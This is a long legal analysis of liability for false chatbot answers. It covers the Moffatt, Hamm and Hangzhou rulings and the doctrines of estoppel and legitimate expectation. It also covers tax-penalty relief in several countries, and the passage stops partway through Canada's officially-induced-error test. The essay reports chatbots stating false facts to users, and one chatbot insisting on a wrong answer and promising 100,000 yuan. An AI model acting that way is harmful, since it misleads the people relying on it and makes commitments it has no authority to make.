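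Moffatt is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. Rivers decided it on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. A higher court with lawyers on both sides would probably spend far longer on duty and negligence.

It is also unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used a language model. An Air Canada spokesperson said the chatbot predated generative AI, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations* in the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine*. If so, somebody probably wrote the false sentence in advance. Carelessness is easier to infer from that than from one false answer among thousands that a model generated. The case therefore offers little guidance on what counts as reasonable care with a language model.

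### The doctors who weren't specialists

In the German case, a chatbot invented qualifications for two doctors. The doctors, who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, run Aesthetify, a company that sells minimally invasive beauty treatments. In April 2025 the company's website chatbot told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered an appointment. Neither had completed any specialist training. In reply to further questions, the chatbot gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany.

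The company said the chatbot had been trained only on the company's web pages and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false claim about the doctors' qualifications. If the company was right about the training, limiting the chatbot to accurate sources did not prevent the error.

A consumer association demanded that Aesthetify sign an undertaking not to repeat the claims and pay €260 for the warning letter. The company corrected the chatbot but refused both demands, so the association sued. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026, according to the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*.

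The court applied Germany's Act against Unfair Competition, which forbids misleading commercial conduct that could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise make. The claimant, the association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. The association did not have to find a patient who had believed the chatbot, or prove negligence or financial loss.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on its answers. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the company used to talk to potential patients, and its answers as the company's own conduct. The court also said that the company had fixed the problem easily, which proved that it controlled the chatbot. Aesthetify had added an instruction to respond neutrally to questions about specialists and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist".

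The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the case had depended on a duty to take precautions. People considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the company should have expected the question and made sure before launch that the chatbot would not answer it wrongly. This reasoning is more useful to other operators than the brief finding of negligence in Moffatt because it identifies the precaution the company should have taken.

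Aesthetify also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check its answers. The court replied that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines err less than humans. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted them. The second point is a good reply, but the judgment cites no data for either. The court left open whether an operator is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, which matters because people often ask such questions.

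The company must not repeat the claims, and each culpable breach could cost it up to €250,000. It had to pay only the €260, plus interest, for the past error. The defendant was the doctors' company, although DLA Piper describes the doctors themselves as liable. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

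### A chatbot's promise to pay

On 29 June 2025 a user in China asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. It gave him false information about one of the campuses, insisted it was right when he objected, and then promised him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong. After he produced the university's own admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

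Sources disagree about when he lost. A note by Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG gives January 2026. But lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, writing in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable* (2026), date the ruling to December 2025 and report that the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had taken effect. Parties in China normally have 15 days to appeal before a judgment takes effect, so the court must have ruled in December or slightly earlier. The January date probably comes from the press coverage, which appeared near the end of that month. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026), for instance, reported the case on 27 January.

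The full judgment was not public as of February 2026. The most detailed account is a Chinese newspaper report, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), whose title describes the case as the country's first lawsuit over a generative AI hallucination. It gives four reasons why the promise did not bind the developer:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the developer's messenger, agent or representative.
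- The developer had not used the model to set or communicate a promise of this kind.
- Ordinary social attitudes and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the developer had ever agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

The first reason resembles the separate-entity defence but has a different effect. Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, would have made the chatbot responsible for its own words. The Hangzhou court held that the chatbot had no legal capacity to make a promise, and then considered separately whether the developer had done anything wrong.

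The court applied the ordinary rule of fault to that question because it classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product. Product liability would have made the developer responsible even without fault. The court reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use against which to test its quality, that information is not usually highly dangerous, and that developers cannot fully foresee or control the output. It also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry.

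A developer must still strictly screen out illegal content, prominently warn users that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which the court counted as evidence of reasonable care.

The claim would have failed even if the developer had been careless. The user said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his rights, but he gave no evidence of any loss. The court also found that the false answer, which he had disputed in the same conversation, had not materially affected his decision about applying.

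### Why the results differ

| | Moffatt | Hamm | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | A customer | A consumer association | A user |
| Who was sued | An airline, over the chatbot on its website | A beauty-treatment company, over the chatbot on its website | The developer of a general-purpose chatbot |
| False answer | A refund is available after travel | The company's doctors are specialists | A university's campus |
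| Legal duty | Take reasonable care not to mislead customers | Do not mislead consumers, with or without fault | Take reasonable care, including warnings and standard accuracy measures |
| Loss proved | The difference between two fares | None needed | None |
| Result | C$650.88 in damages | An order to stop, and €260 in costs | Claim dismissed |

Much of the difference comes from who was sued. Air Canada and Aesthetify used chatbots to answer questions about their own businesses, so each could easily have checked the answers. The Chinese developer did not run the university, and its users could ask about anything.

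English lawyers draw a similar distinction. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI (Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026)). According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a court would probably treat what a chatbot says on a business's website as a statement by the business. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that developers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for downstream harm they could not foresee. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other subjects.

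Developers can also be held liable. In June 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026).

Liability also depends on the kind of claim. DLA Piper suggests that Moffatt and Hamm may show courts making companies strictly liable, in effect, for what their website chatbots say. The order in Hamm did not require fault, but Moffatt is weak evidence of strict liability. Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and the airline offered no evidence that it had taken any, so an airline with good records of testing its chatbot might have won.

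The courts still disagree somewhat after allowing for these differences. The Hangzhou court gave the developer credit for telling users that answers might be wrong, while the court in Hamm refused to assume that consumers distrust chatbots. A patient on a clinic's website has more reason to trust the answers than someone asking a general chatbot about a university, but the courts also seem to differ on what an ordinary user believes.

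### Which steps carry over to a public body?

The tribunal that heard Moffatt could not have heard the same complaint against Canada's tax agency. It cannot decide claims against a provincial or federal government, and its limit for small claims is C$5,000, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act*. The consultation on the British statement also excluded public law and taxation (CMS's *UKJT consultation*). Anyone applying these rulings to a government chatbot must therefore argue by analogy.

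Rivers's answer to the separate-entity defence applies easily to cities, because a chatbot is not a legal person on a city's website or an airline's. Buying the chatbot from a vendor shouldn't help the city much either, since the Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible for the contractor that had built its chatbot. The city might be able to recover money from the vendor, but that would be a separate dispute.

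The duty of care is harder to apply to a government agency. Rivers based it on a commercial relationship, and a tenant asking about the invented heating grant isn't buying anything. The tenant would need another basis, perhaps that the agency had invited people to use the chatbot to find out what they were entitled to. Courts may hesitate to accept this, because an agency serving the whole country could then owe a duty to millions of people. In some countries the state also has legal immunities that airlines don't have.

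If a court found a duty of care, it would test for negligence much as it does with a company. Slaughter and May's summary of the British statement focuses on careless decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than on the false answer itself. Claimants may find such decisions easier to prove against public bodies, because auditors publish reports on those bodies. New York kept its chatbot online after learning of its errors, and the IRS had never checked its collections chatbot. The Government Digital Service could cite its pilots in its defence.

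An agency might also cite the Hangzhou ruling and argue that warnings and RAG amount to reasonable care. That argument is weaker for an agency than for a general-purpose developer, because the agency chose the subject, wrote the guidance and can predict the common questions, which puts it closer to Aesthetify's position.

Claimants would also have to show reasonable reliance on a government chatbot, which may be easier given how much people trust government websites. But many agencies tell users not to rely on their chatbots. Air Canada doesn't appear to have pleaded any disclaimer, so Moffatt leaves open whether such a warning would defeat a claim.

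The calculation of loss needs the most care. Air Canada wrote its own refund policy and could have honoured the chatbot's version for a few hundred dollars. An agency usually has no power to pay a grant that the statute withholds, and whether a citizen can hold it to its answer is a separate question from compensation. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put people where they would have been without the false statement. Suppose the heating grant is worth £300, and the chatbot gives wrong answers to two tenants:

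- The first tenant qualifies, but the chatbot says she doesn't, and she misses the deadline. Without the error she would have had the grant, so she has lost £300.
- The second tenant doesn't qualify, but the chatbot says he does, and he spends £80 on an extra heater. He was never entitled to the grant, so his loss is at most £80, less whatever the heater is worth to him.

Moffatt's award fits this approach if the airline would have given the reduced fare to someone who asked before flying, though Rivers did not explain the award that way.

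Negligent misrepresentation also offers little help to people who never used the chatbot. If a New York landlord turned a family away on the chatbot's advice, the family might have a claim against the landlord. But a claim like Moffatt's against the city would fail, because the family could not show that they had relied on the chatbot's answer themselves.

An order like the one in Hamm would suit that situation better, because it stops the false answer without anyone having to identify someone it harmed. The German statute covers conduct connected with selling goods or services, so it probably wouldn't apply to a housing or tax agency's answers. A similar power over public bodies would have let a tenants' organisation in New York ask a court to stop the chatbot's answers on housing vouchers.

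## Can a citizen hold the state to a wrong answer?

A citizen usually cannot hold the state to a wrong answer. In the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, the law normally determines a person's tax, benefit or permission, even if an official told them something different. Each country makes exceptions, but a chatbot user would find the conditions hard to meet. No court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's answer binds the public body that runs it, so the cases below concern answers from officials, helplines, manuals and websites.

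Much depends on whether the wrong answer hides a benefit or promises one that doesn't exist in law. In the heating-grant example, one misinformed tenant, Anna, missed the deadline for a grant she was entitled to, and the other, Ben, bought a heater because he expected a grant he wasn't entitled to. The legislature meant Anna to have the money, but not Ben. Courts are reluctant to order payment to either of them, even late payment to Anna, but legislatures have sometimes helped people in her position.

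### Three American cases

American courts treat these claims as estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins. Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945, wheat growers in Idaho applied to insure 460 acres with a government-owned insurer. They told its local agents that they were reseeding 400 acres of winter wheat, and the agents assured them that the whole crop was insurable. But regulations published the month before excluded reseeded wheat. Drought destroyed most of the crop that July, and the insurer refused to pay.

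The Court accepted that the growers had reasonably believed they were insured, and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. It still ruled against them five to four. Congress had allowed the government insurer to set its terms by regulation, and publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, bound everyone to those terms whether or not they had read them. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that a farmer who tried to keep up with the Register "would never get time to plant any crops".

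Merrill is harsher than it may look. The crop insurer had written the rule that its agents got wrong, but it could still rely on that rule because it was part of the government. Air Canada, a private company, had to honour its chatbot's answer even though its own refund policy was different.

In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a non-profit provider of home health care wanted to know whether Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, would cover the salaries of staff already paid for by a federal job-training grant. It asked Travelers, the insurance company that handled its Medicare payments for the government. Travelers said more than once, always orally, that Medicare would cover the salaries. The provider received $71,480 it was not entitled to, and expanded from about 4,000 home visits a year to over 81,000. The government then demanded the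 money back.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the provider had not met even the ordinary requirements for estoppel. Repaying money it should never have received was not a sufficient loss, even though doing so might force it to cut services. Its reliance was also unreasonable, because it had only oral advice from Travelers, which it knew could not decide policy. The Court trusted written advice more because the author has to think about it and others can review it.

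That reasoning fits a scripted chatbot fairly well, since lawyers can check its replies in advance. A language model's reply is also in writing, but nobody considers or reviews it before the user reads it.

The government had asked the Court to rule that estoppel could never apply against it. The Court declined, mentioning citizens' interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government. Lower courts took this as encouragement to apply estoppel against the government, and one ruled for Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder.

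Richmond received a disability pension because of poor eyesight and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of the current pay for his old job. Before 1982, he would have lost it only after reaching that limit in two consecutive years, but Congress had reduced this to one. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist explained the old two-year rule and gave him a 1981 official form with the same rule. Richmond earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

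Richmond lost again at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as a statute provides, and the statute denied him the pension for those months. If officials' advice could override a statute, officials who disliked a new limit on benefits could defeat it by telling people it didn't apply. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He argued that Congress had already set aside money for the pension programme, so the dispute was only about the rules for running it. His objection is fair, but six justices took the other view.

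Ben would therefore lose a claim for the grant against a federal agency, however clear and careless its chatbot's answer. In Richmond, the Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed when no public money is at stake, but the precedents on permissions are not encouraging. In 1917 the Court held that officials' unauthorised statements did not stop the government from keeping a power company's lines and buildings out of a public forest. State courts have their own rules for states and cities, so Richmond would not govern a claim about New York's chatbot.

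### When advice binds the British tax authority

British courts usually address this through legitimate expectation, a doctrine that may require an authority to keep a clear assurance it has given. Monckton Chambers' *The Quick Guide to Legitimate Expectation in Tax Cases* (2018) summarises how the doctrine applies to HMRC, the UK's tax authority. Taxpayers can generally rely on an HMRC ruling if they gave full details of the transaction when they asked for it and the ruling is clear, unambiguous and free of any relevant qualification. Published guidance can create a similar entitlement.

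HMRC's instructions to its own staff are less generous. In HMRC's *ADML1200*, the starting point is that wrong advice does not bind HMRC, which has a legal duty to collect the correct amount of tax. It can let tax go only if that brings in more money overall, for example when collecting £50 would cost £500. HMRC's *ADML1300* sets six tests, and the taxpayer must meet all of them:

- The taxpayer made it plain that they wanted fully considered advice and explained what they would use it for.
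- They supplied all the relevant information.
- HMRC's advice was clear, unambiguous and without qualification.
- They acted on it, or held back because of it.
- Applying the law would cause them a real loss, which means more than disappointment.
- Applying the law would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power.

The owner in LITRG's test gives a house to her sister after GOV.UK Chat wrongly tells her that she won't owe capital gains tax. If she would otherwise have kept the house, she has acted on the answer and lost by it. But a one-line question hardly makes it clear that she wants fully considered advice, and the chatbot isn't supposed to give advice. She may also not have said whether she ever lived in the house, which can affect the tax.

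HMRC could also argue that the answer wasn't its own, because the Government Digital Service runs the chatbot. Richmond met this argument early in his case, when the board that first reviewed his claim pointed out that the Navy had misinformed him but a different agency paid his pension. A British court might be less receptive to the argument, since GOV.UK is meant to spare people from having to know which department is responsible for what.

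A successful claim also protects the taxpayer only for past periods. Under HMRC's *ADML2000*, staff tell the taxpayer how the law really applies and when to start following it, normally from the date HMRC pointed out the error. A landlord who had claimed a wrong deduction for three years on HMRC's advice might keep the benefit for those years but would have to stop claiming the deduction in the fourth.

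### Does a standing warning defeat the claim?

Which? thinks a GOV.UK Chat error is unlikely to get anyone out of a fine, because the app repeatedly tells people to check the official guidance and links to it. HMRC could make the same argument about the tax itself, because if every reply comes with a warning that it may be wrong, perhaps no reply is "without qualification".

The courts have been slightly less strict about HMRC's published manuals, which also carry a disclaimer. In Aozora, a dispute about relief for tax paid in the United States, the High Court accepted that a statement in a manual was clear and unqualified enough for a taxpayer to rely on. Tax Adviser magazine notes that the disclaimer didn't prevent this, and that the preface containing it also told readers what they could assume.

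According to Ross Martin's *No legitimate expectation that HMRC manuals were correct*, the Court of Appeal agreed that Aozora could rely on the statement, but ruled against the company because the court did not think HMRC's change of mind was unfair enough. The manual gave only HMRC's opinion of the law, and Aozora had specialist advisers who could form their own. A person asking a chatbot about a house gift has a more sympathetic case because she probably has no adviser.

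The warnings mattered much more in Samarkand, a case about a film partnership. Taxation's *Can we rely revenue manuals* explains that the manual contained explicit warnings that it might not apply where there was tax avoidance. The tribunal read the manual as a whole and easily concluded that HMRC was not bound.

GOV.UK Chat's warning falls between these examples. Like the general disclaimer in Aozora, it covers every subject, so it doesn't alert the owner of the house to a particular problem with her answer. But it is a warning about accuracy, and the app asks people to check each reply. HMRC's preface lets readers assume that the guidance will apply in normal cases, but the chatbot's warning discourages that assumption. A court would probably treat the warning as a relevant qualification.

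The user's best reply is that the same warning accompanies right and wrong answers, so it gives no reason to doubt any particular answer. The government also launched the chatbot so that people would use its answers. These arguments might persuade a court if the linked page was also wrong or vague, but then the user would do better to base the claim on the page. If the page was right, the government can argue that the correct rule was one click away. The Canadian tribunal rejected that argument when Air Canada made it, but Moffatt had to show only reasonable reliance, not an abuse of power.

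The user also needs proof of what the chatbot told them. Which? reports that the app keeps conversations for 90 days and the government keeps logs for 12 months. HMRC can open an enquiry into a tax return after both periods have ended, so anyone planning to act on an answer should save a copy.

### Two benefit decisions from 2026

The tribunals that hear British benefit appeals often avoid legitimate expectation and look for an answer in the regulations. In the Upper Tribunal case *Martin Paterson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), Paterson had recently returned from Ireland when he rang a government helpline on 22 October 2023 to claim universal credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The helpline wrongly told him that he had to wait three months. The department noted some doubt about whether the helpline was the source of this advice, because Paterson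 had also mentioned advice from his local council. He claimed online on 12 December with help from a Jobcentre, and the department paid him only from that date.

A lower tribunal found that none of the regulations' grounds for excusing a late claim applied. On appeal, Judge Citron did not hold the department to the helpline's answer. He asked instead whether the phone call might itself have been a valid claim.

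The regulations allow some people to claim by phone. If a phone claim is incomplete, the department must explain what is missing, and the claimant normally has a month from that explanation to correct it. A corrected claim counts from the date of the call. If nobody told Paterson what was missing, his month may never have started. Alternatively, an online claim made with a Jobcentre's help can count from the day the claimant first told the department they needed help, which in Paterson's case might also have been the day of the call.

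The lower tribunal had not established the facts needed to decide either point, so the judge sent the case back for a new hearing. The department had supported the appeal. Paterson could still win the seven weeks of benefit at the new hearing, but the Upper Tribunal had no power to award the compensation he also asked for.

Someone who gets the same wrong answer from a chatbot would have a weaker case, because a chat is not a call to the department's claims line and GOV.UK Chat doesn't take claims. The user could try to argue that by messaging the chatbot they told the department they needed help, but they would have to explain how, since another department runs the chatbot.

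In the Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v E (BB)* (2026), the complaint was that a government service had failed to give information. The service, Tell Us Once, lets bereaved people report a death to several parts of government at once. Mrs E applied for Bereavement Support Payment nearly four years after her husband died, long after the time limit. A lower tribunal allowed her claim, reasoning that Tell Us Once should have told her about the payment and that the failure was negligent and discriminatory.

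Judge Scolding held on 12 February 2026 that this was wrong in law. Tell Us Once is not obliged to tell people which benefits they can claim, and its failure to do so was neither negligent nor a breach of equality law. Although Mrs E had mental health problems, the cut-off date did not breach her human rights either.

The decision makes it hard to complain that a chatbot failed to mention a benefit nobody had asked about. It helps an agency less when its chatbot gives an incomplete answer to a direct question. When Anna asks whether she can get the heating grant and the reply leaves out the rule on tenancy agreements, the agency has told her something misleading rather than stayed silent.

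### Is a chatbot an officer?

Some benefit rules make allowances for wrong official information. Under the UK's 2013 regulations on benefit claims, a person can claim jobseeker's allowance up to three months late if information from "an officer of the Department for Work and Pensions" led them to think that a claim would fail. They must also show that nobody could reasonably have expected them to claim sooner.

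The same regulations cover universal credit, but they don't list wrong information from an officer as an excuse for claiming it late, so Paterson had to look for another route. Tribunals can't add that excuse themselves because, as the Upper Tribunal explained in *AM v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the department must extend the time only in the circumstances the legislation identifies.

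A tribunal might treat a chatbot as an officer, even though the word would not ordinarily cover one. In *The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v PG (JSA)*, an Upper Tribunal judge considering an older version of the jobseeker's allowance rule directed a lower tribunal to treat pages on DirectGov, the government website that GOV.UK replaced, as information that an officer had given the claimant. If a web page written for everybody can count, the argument for counting a chatbot's reply to one person's question is stronger. But this was a direction in a single appeal, and it would carry less weight if the department had not contested the point.

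The position may differ when a contractor runs the chatbot. The Upper Tribunal (2018) dismissed an appeal by a man whom an employee of A4e, a company that ran part of a back-to-work scheme for the department, had misinformed in 2012. The appeal depended on whether that employee was an officer. A department could cite this decision if a supplier's call-centre bot gave a wrong answer under the supplier's own name. If the chatbot carried the department's name, the case would look more like DirectGov.

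Claimants have had more success relying on the word "information". In an older income support case on the BAILII database, the appeal judge held that the information need not have been about the late claim itself. The older version of the rule also covers written advice from a solicitor, a doctor, a local authority or an advice agency, according to guidance the Upper Tribunal has quoted. A typed reply from a council's chatbot could arguably count as written advice from a local authority, in which case it wouldn't matter whether the chatbot was an officer.

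The United States has a similar rule for Social Security. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled against a claimant who had not filed a written application in time. Congress responded in 1989 with a law for people who miss out on benefits because an official misinforms them. The Social Security Administration's *Deemed filing date in a case of misinformation* gives the example of a widow who asks about benefits at 60. An employee wrongly tells her to wait until she is 62. When she applies, the agency can treat her as having applied at 60. Incomplete information can also count as misinformation if the employee should have given the missing part.

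However, the information must come from "one of our employees" in reply to a specific request. The Social Security Administration's staff instructions, *GN 00204.008 Misinformation* (2023), exclude general information on the agency's website because it doesn't cover the exceptions that apply in particular cases. A chatbot's reply fits neither description well, because it responds to a specific request but doesn't come from an employee. Anna could point out that a saved chat resembles a document the agency issued in reply to a request, which the agency accepts as good evidence of misinformation, but she would probably still lose on the literal wording.

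### The Dutch and German rules

In a judgment of 26 September 1979, the Dutch Supreme Court held that taxpayers normally bear the risk of wrong information from the tax authority. The authority must stand by what it said only if the taxpayer acted on the information, suffered a loss beyond the tax legally owed, and could not reasonably have recognised the mistake.

Suppose the authority wrongly tells two homeowners that they can deduct the cost of insulation, and each spends €5,000 on it. One had already signed the contract, so the answer caused no loss and that homeowner owes the normal tax. The other would not have bought the insulation without the answer, and may be able to claim the deduction. The provider in Heckler failed for much the same reason as the homeowner who had already signed.

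A chatbot's general warning wouldn't necessarily defeat a Dutch taxpayer's claim, because it doesn't help the taxpayer recognise a mistake in a particular answer, but a link to a page with the correct rule might defeat the claim. Dutch courts give taxpayers stronger protection when a tax inspector who knows the facts commits to treating a particular taxpayer in a certain way, but a chatbot's reply looks more like information than a commitment.

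German law puts more weight on form. Under section 38 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority's promise to make or not make a particular decision is valid only if it is in writing and comes from the authority responsible for that decision. The social security code has a matching rule for benefits. An electronic document can count as writing if it meets extra requirements, such as a qualified electronic signature, but an ordinary chat reply doesn't meet them. Taxpayers who want certainty before a transaction can apply for a binding ruling, but they must describe their plans precisely.

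This formality protects officials from being held to casual promises, and would protect a chatbot's operator too. But German social courts have developed a remedy for people who lose a benefit because an authority failed to advise them properly. The authority must put them in the position they would have been in with correct advice, as long as the law permits that result. It can treat Anna's late application as on time, but it can't pay Ben a grant for which he never qualified.

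### Should the answer or the law prevail?

The best argument for the strict rule is that the legislature makes the law. When it limits a grant to certain tenants, it has decided how to spend public money, and a mistake by an official or a chatbot should not change that decision. Binding the state to the mistake would also be unfair to tenants in Ben's position who read the rules correctly and never applied. Other people may lose rights as well. If New York had to stand by its chatbot's answer that landlords can refuse housing vouchers, families with vouchers would lose their protection against being turned away.

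Language models strengthen the argument in one respect. In Richmond, the Court worried that officials and citizens might collude to get round the law. With a chatbot, a leading question may be enough to get the answer a person wants, without any collusion. If the answers were binding, people could rephrase a question until they got a useful answer and then save it. A single fault could also commit an agency to thousands of payments before anyone noticed.

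The Court in Richmond also predicted that the government would give less advice if it were liable for it, and that people who could not afford lawyers would suffer most. An agency might well shut down a chatbot if every wrong answer cost it money. But the Court offered little evidence for its prediction. Social Security staff still answer questions, even though Congress changed the law to make the agency correct for some of its employees' mistakes. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because that rule is narrow.

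The case for protecting people who rely on a wrong official answer rests on the rule of law. Daly, in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration* (2024), explains that even on a modest view of that ideal, people should be able to learn the legal consequences of an action before they commit to it. Governments should help by explaining the rules. Someone who asks an official chatbot is doing what this ideal encourages. The agency chose the tool and can test it, while the person asking usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Jackson made a similar point about the wheat growers, who could hardly have been expected to know more about the regulations than the government's own agents.

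But Daly's account supports the strict rule too, because it also calls for officials to apply the law as written. The two sides conflict directly in Ben's case, and there the strict rule seems right about the grant. They hardly conflict in Anna's case, because the legislature wanted her to have the money and the only obstacle is a deadline she missed because of the agency's answer.

A legislature could help Anna with a small change. The British and American rules on late claims are already meant to protect people from losing a benefit because an official misled them. They would cover Anna if they referred to information from the agency, including its automated tools, instead of from an officer or employee. Britain would also need to extend its rule to universal credit. Claimants would still have to show what they asked and what the chatbot replied, which should be easier than proving what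 somebody said on the phone, provided the agency keeps its logs long enough. Ben would still not get the grant, and any money for his heater would have to come as compensation.

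## Does a wrong official answer excuse a penalty or earn compensation?

A wrong official answer often excuses a penalty but seldom earns compensation. Someone who underpays tax after following a chatbot normally still owes the tax. But penalties usually depend on fault, and a person who asked the authority and followed its answer can argue that they took care. Waiving a penalty also avoids the main objection to binding the state in *Richmond*, which was that doing so would pay someone a benefit the legislature had withheld.

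### American tax penalties

The usual US penalty for an inaccurate return is 20% of the amount at issue, according to the law firm Wood LLP. If a taxpayer claimed a deduction based on a wrong answer from the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant and underpaid by $6,000, the penalty would be $1,200. Relief can remove the penalty, but the taxpayer still owes the $6,000 and the interest on it.

A statute requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by its wrong written advice. According to the IRS's *Penalty relief due to statutory exception*, the advice must answer a written request, and the taxpayer needs a copy of the advice, the penalty notice and an explanation of how they relied on the advice. A typed question and reply arguably count as a written request and written advice, but the advice must come from an officer or employee, and the IRS's automated tool displays a notice that its answers are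 not written advice under this rule, as Procedurally Taxing's *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021) points out.

The taxpayer would do better to claim reasonable cause, which means showing ordinary care and prudence. The IRS's *Introduction and Penalty Relief* (2025), a handbook for its staff, allows this for wrong oral advice and for written advice that falls outside the statute. For oral advice, staff consider whether the IRS gave the correct information elsewhere, such as in a form or publication. That would count against a user if the chatbot's reply linked to an accurate page. Staff also look for a note of the question and answer, the date, the office and the employee's name, and a saved chat can supply all of these except the name.

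Wood LLP warns that taxpayers bear the burden of proof and that the IRS usually wins a stalemate. The protection for written advice also ends when the law visibly changes, for example through a new statute or a Supreme Court decision, even if nobody tells the taxpayer. Reusing an answer saved last year is therefore risky.

Someone who filed late because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline may not need to mention the chatbot to avoid a penalty. The IRS waives some penalties for people with three years of timely compliance, and it began moving to an automatic exemption in summer 2026, according to the IRS's *Administrative penalty relief*.

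### Reasonable care in Britain

HMRC does not charge a penalty for an inaccurate return if the taxpayer took reasonable care. One way to do that is to ask HMRC or a tax adviser and follow the advice, according to HMRC's *Compliance checks for penalties of inaccuracies in returns or documents*.

HMRC could argue that asking GOV.UK Chat doesn't count as asking HMRC, because another department runs it. That seems a weak reason to call a taxpayer careless, since carelessness depends on the taxpayer's conduct and the government's own app is a sensible place to ask. But a tribunal might expect more checking from someone giving away a £250,000 flat than from someone declaring £200 of interest.

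A taxpayer can avoid a penalty for a late return if they had a reasonable excuse. According to HMRC's *Reasonable excuse*, misunderstanding an obligation can count, depending on the person's abilities and circumstances. *Reliance on misleading information or guidance from HMRC* (Craggs, 2013) reports a tribunal decision that misleading information from HMRC can also count.

In Perrin (2018), the Upper Tribunal set out how to decide such cases. Suppose a chatbot tells a new landlord that his online tax return is due on 31 March, when the deadline is 31 January. A tribunal would first establish what he says happened and whether he can prove it. It would then ask whether his excuse was objectively reasonable for someone with his experience, which a new landlord could show more easily than an accountant. Finally, it would ask when the excuse ended and whether he then filed without unreasonable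 delay. If HMRC corrected him on 10 February and he filed in July, he would probably lose.

These disputes often depend on proof of what the official said. BKL's *Are we mad?* describes how HMRC penalised a taxpayer called Kirkman for not doing something he said it had told him by phone was unnecessary. He couldn't date the call and HMRC had no record of it, so he lost. Taxation's *HMRC provided clear advice on self assessment* reports a case in which helpline transcripts showed that the taxpayer had received correct advice.

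A chatbot user has less excuse for having no evidence of the advice they received. HMRC lets people print a conversation with its digital assistant or save it as a PDF. Users of GOV.UK Chat would need screenshots, according to Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*. The screenshots should include the question, because an answer is much weaker evidence that the user took care if the user gave incomplete facts.

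### Does Canada offer "no recourse"?

After the critical audit of the Canadian tax agency's phone lines, tax lawyer David Rotfleisch told the Canadian Press, in a report published by CJME, that people who file wrongly after bad phone advice have "no recourse" over the tax itself. He said they can appeal the resulting interest or fees, and won't face penalties for gross negligence. Gwenyth Stadig, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, also warns taxpayers not to assume that relying on the agency in good faith will protect them.

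Canadian law allows the Canada Revenue Agency to cancel penalties and interest. The possible grounds in its published policy include incorrect information given to a taxpayer and errors in material available to the public. A chatbot's answer could fall under either. Relief is discretionary, and the taxpayer normally has to request it within ten years.

The federal cabinet can forgive tax when collecting it would be unjust, and the agency's guidelines list incorrect official advice as a reason to recommend this. Rotfleisch's "no recourse" is therefore slightly too strong about the tax as well, though few people with an ordinary tax bill could count on a cabinet order.

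### A shopkeeper who stops taking cash

Wrong official advice can also stop a prosecution. Suppose Carla owns a café in a city where refusing cash is a crime. The city's chatbot tells her that shops may refuse cash, as New York City's chatbot did. She puts up a "cards only" sign, and the city prosecutes her.

In Canada, Carla could plead officially induced error. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006) confirmed that the accused must prove six things:

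1. She made an error of law, or of mixed law and fact. Carla thought the law let her refuse cash.
2. She considered the legal consequences of her actions. Carla asked the chatbot before changing her policy.
3. The advice came from an appropriate official. This is Carla's main difficulty, because the conditions assume a human adviser.
4. The advice was reasonable. Many shops elsewhere refuse cash, so the answer wouldn't have looked absurd, though a prominent warning would weaken her case.
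5. The advice was wrong. The city's own rule proves that.
6. She relied on the advice. The date on her saved chat must be earlier than the date she put up the sign.

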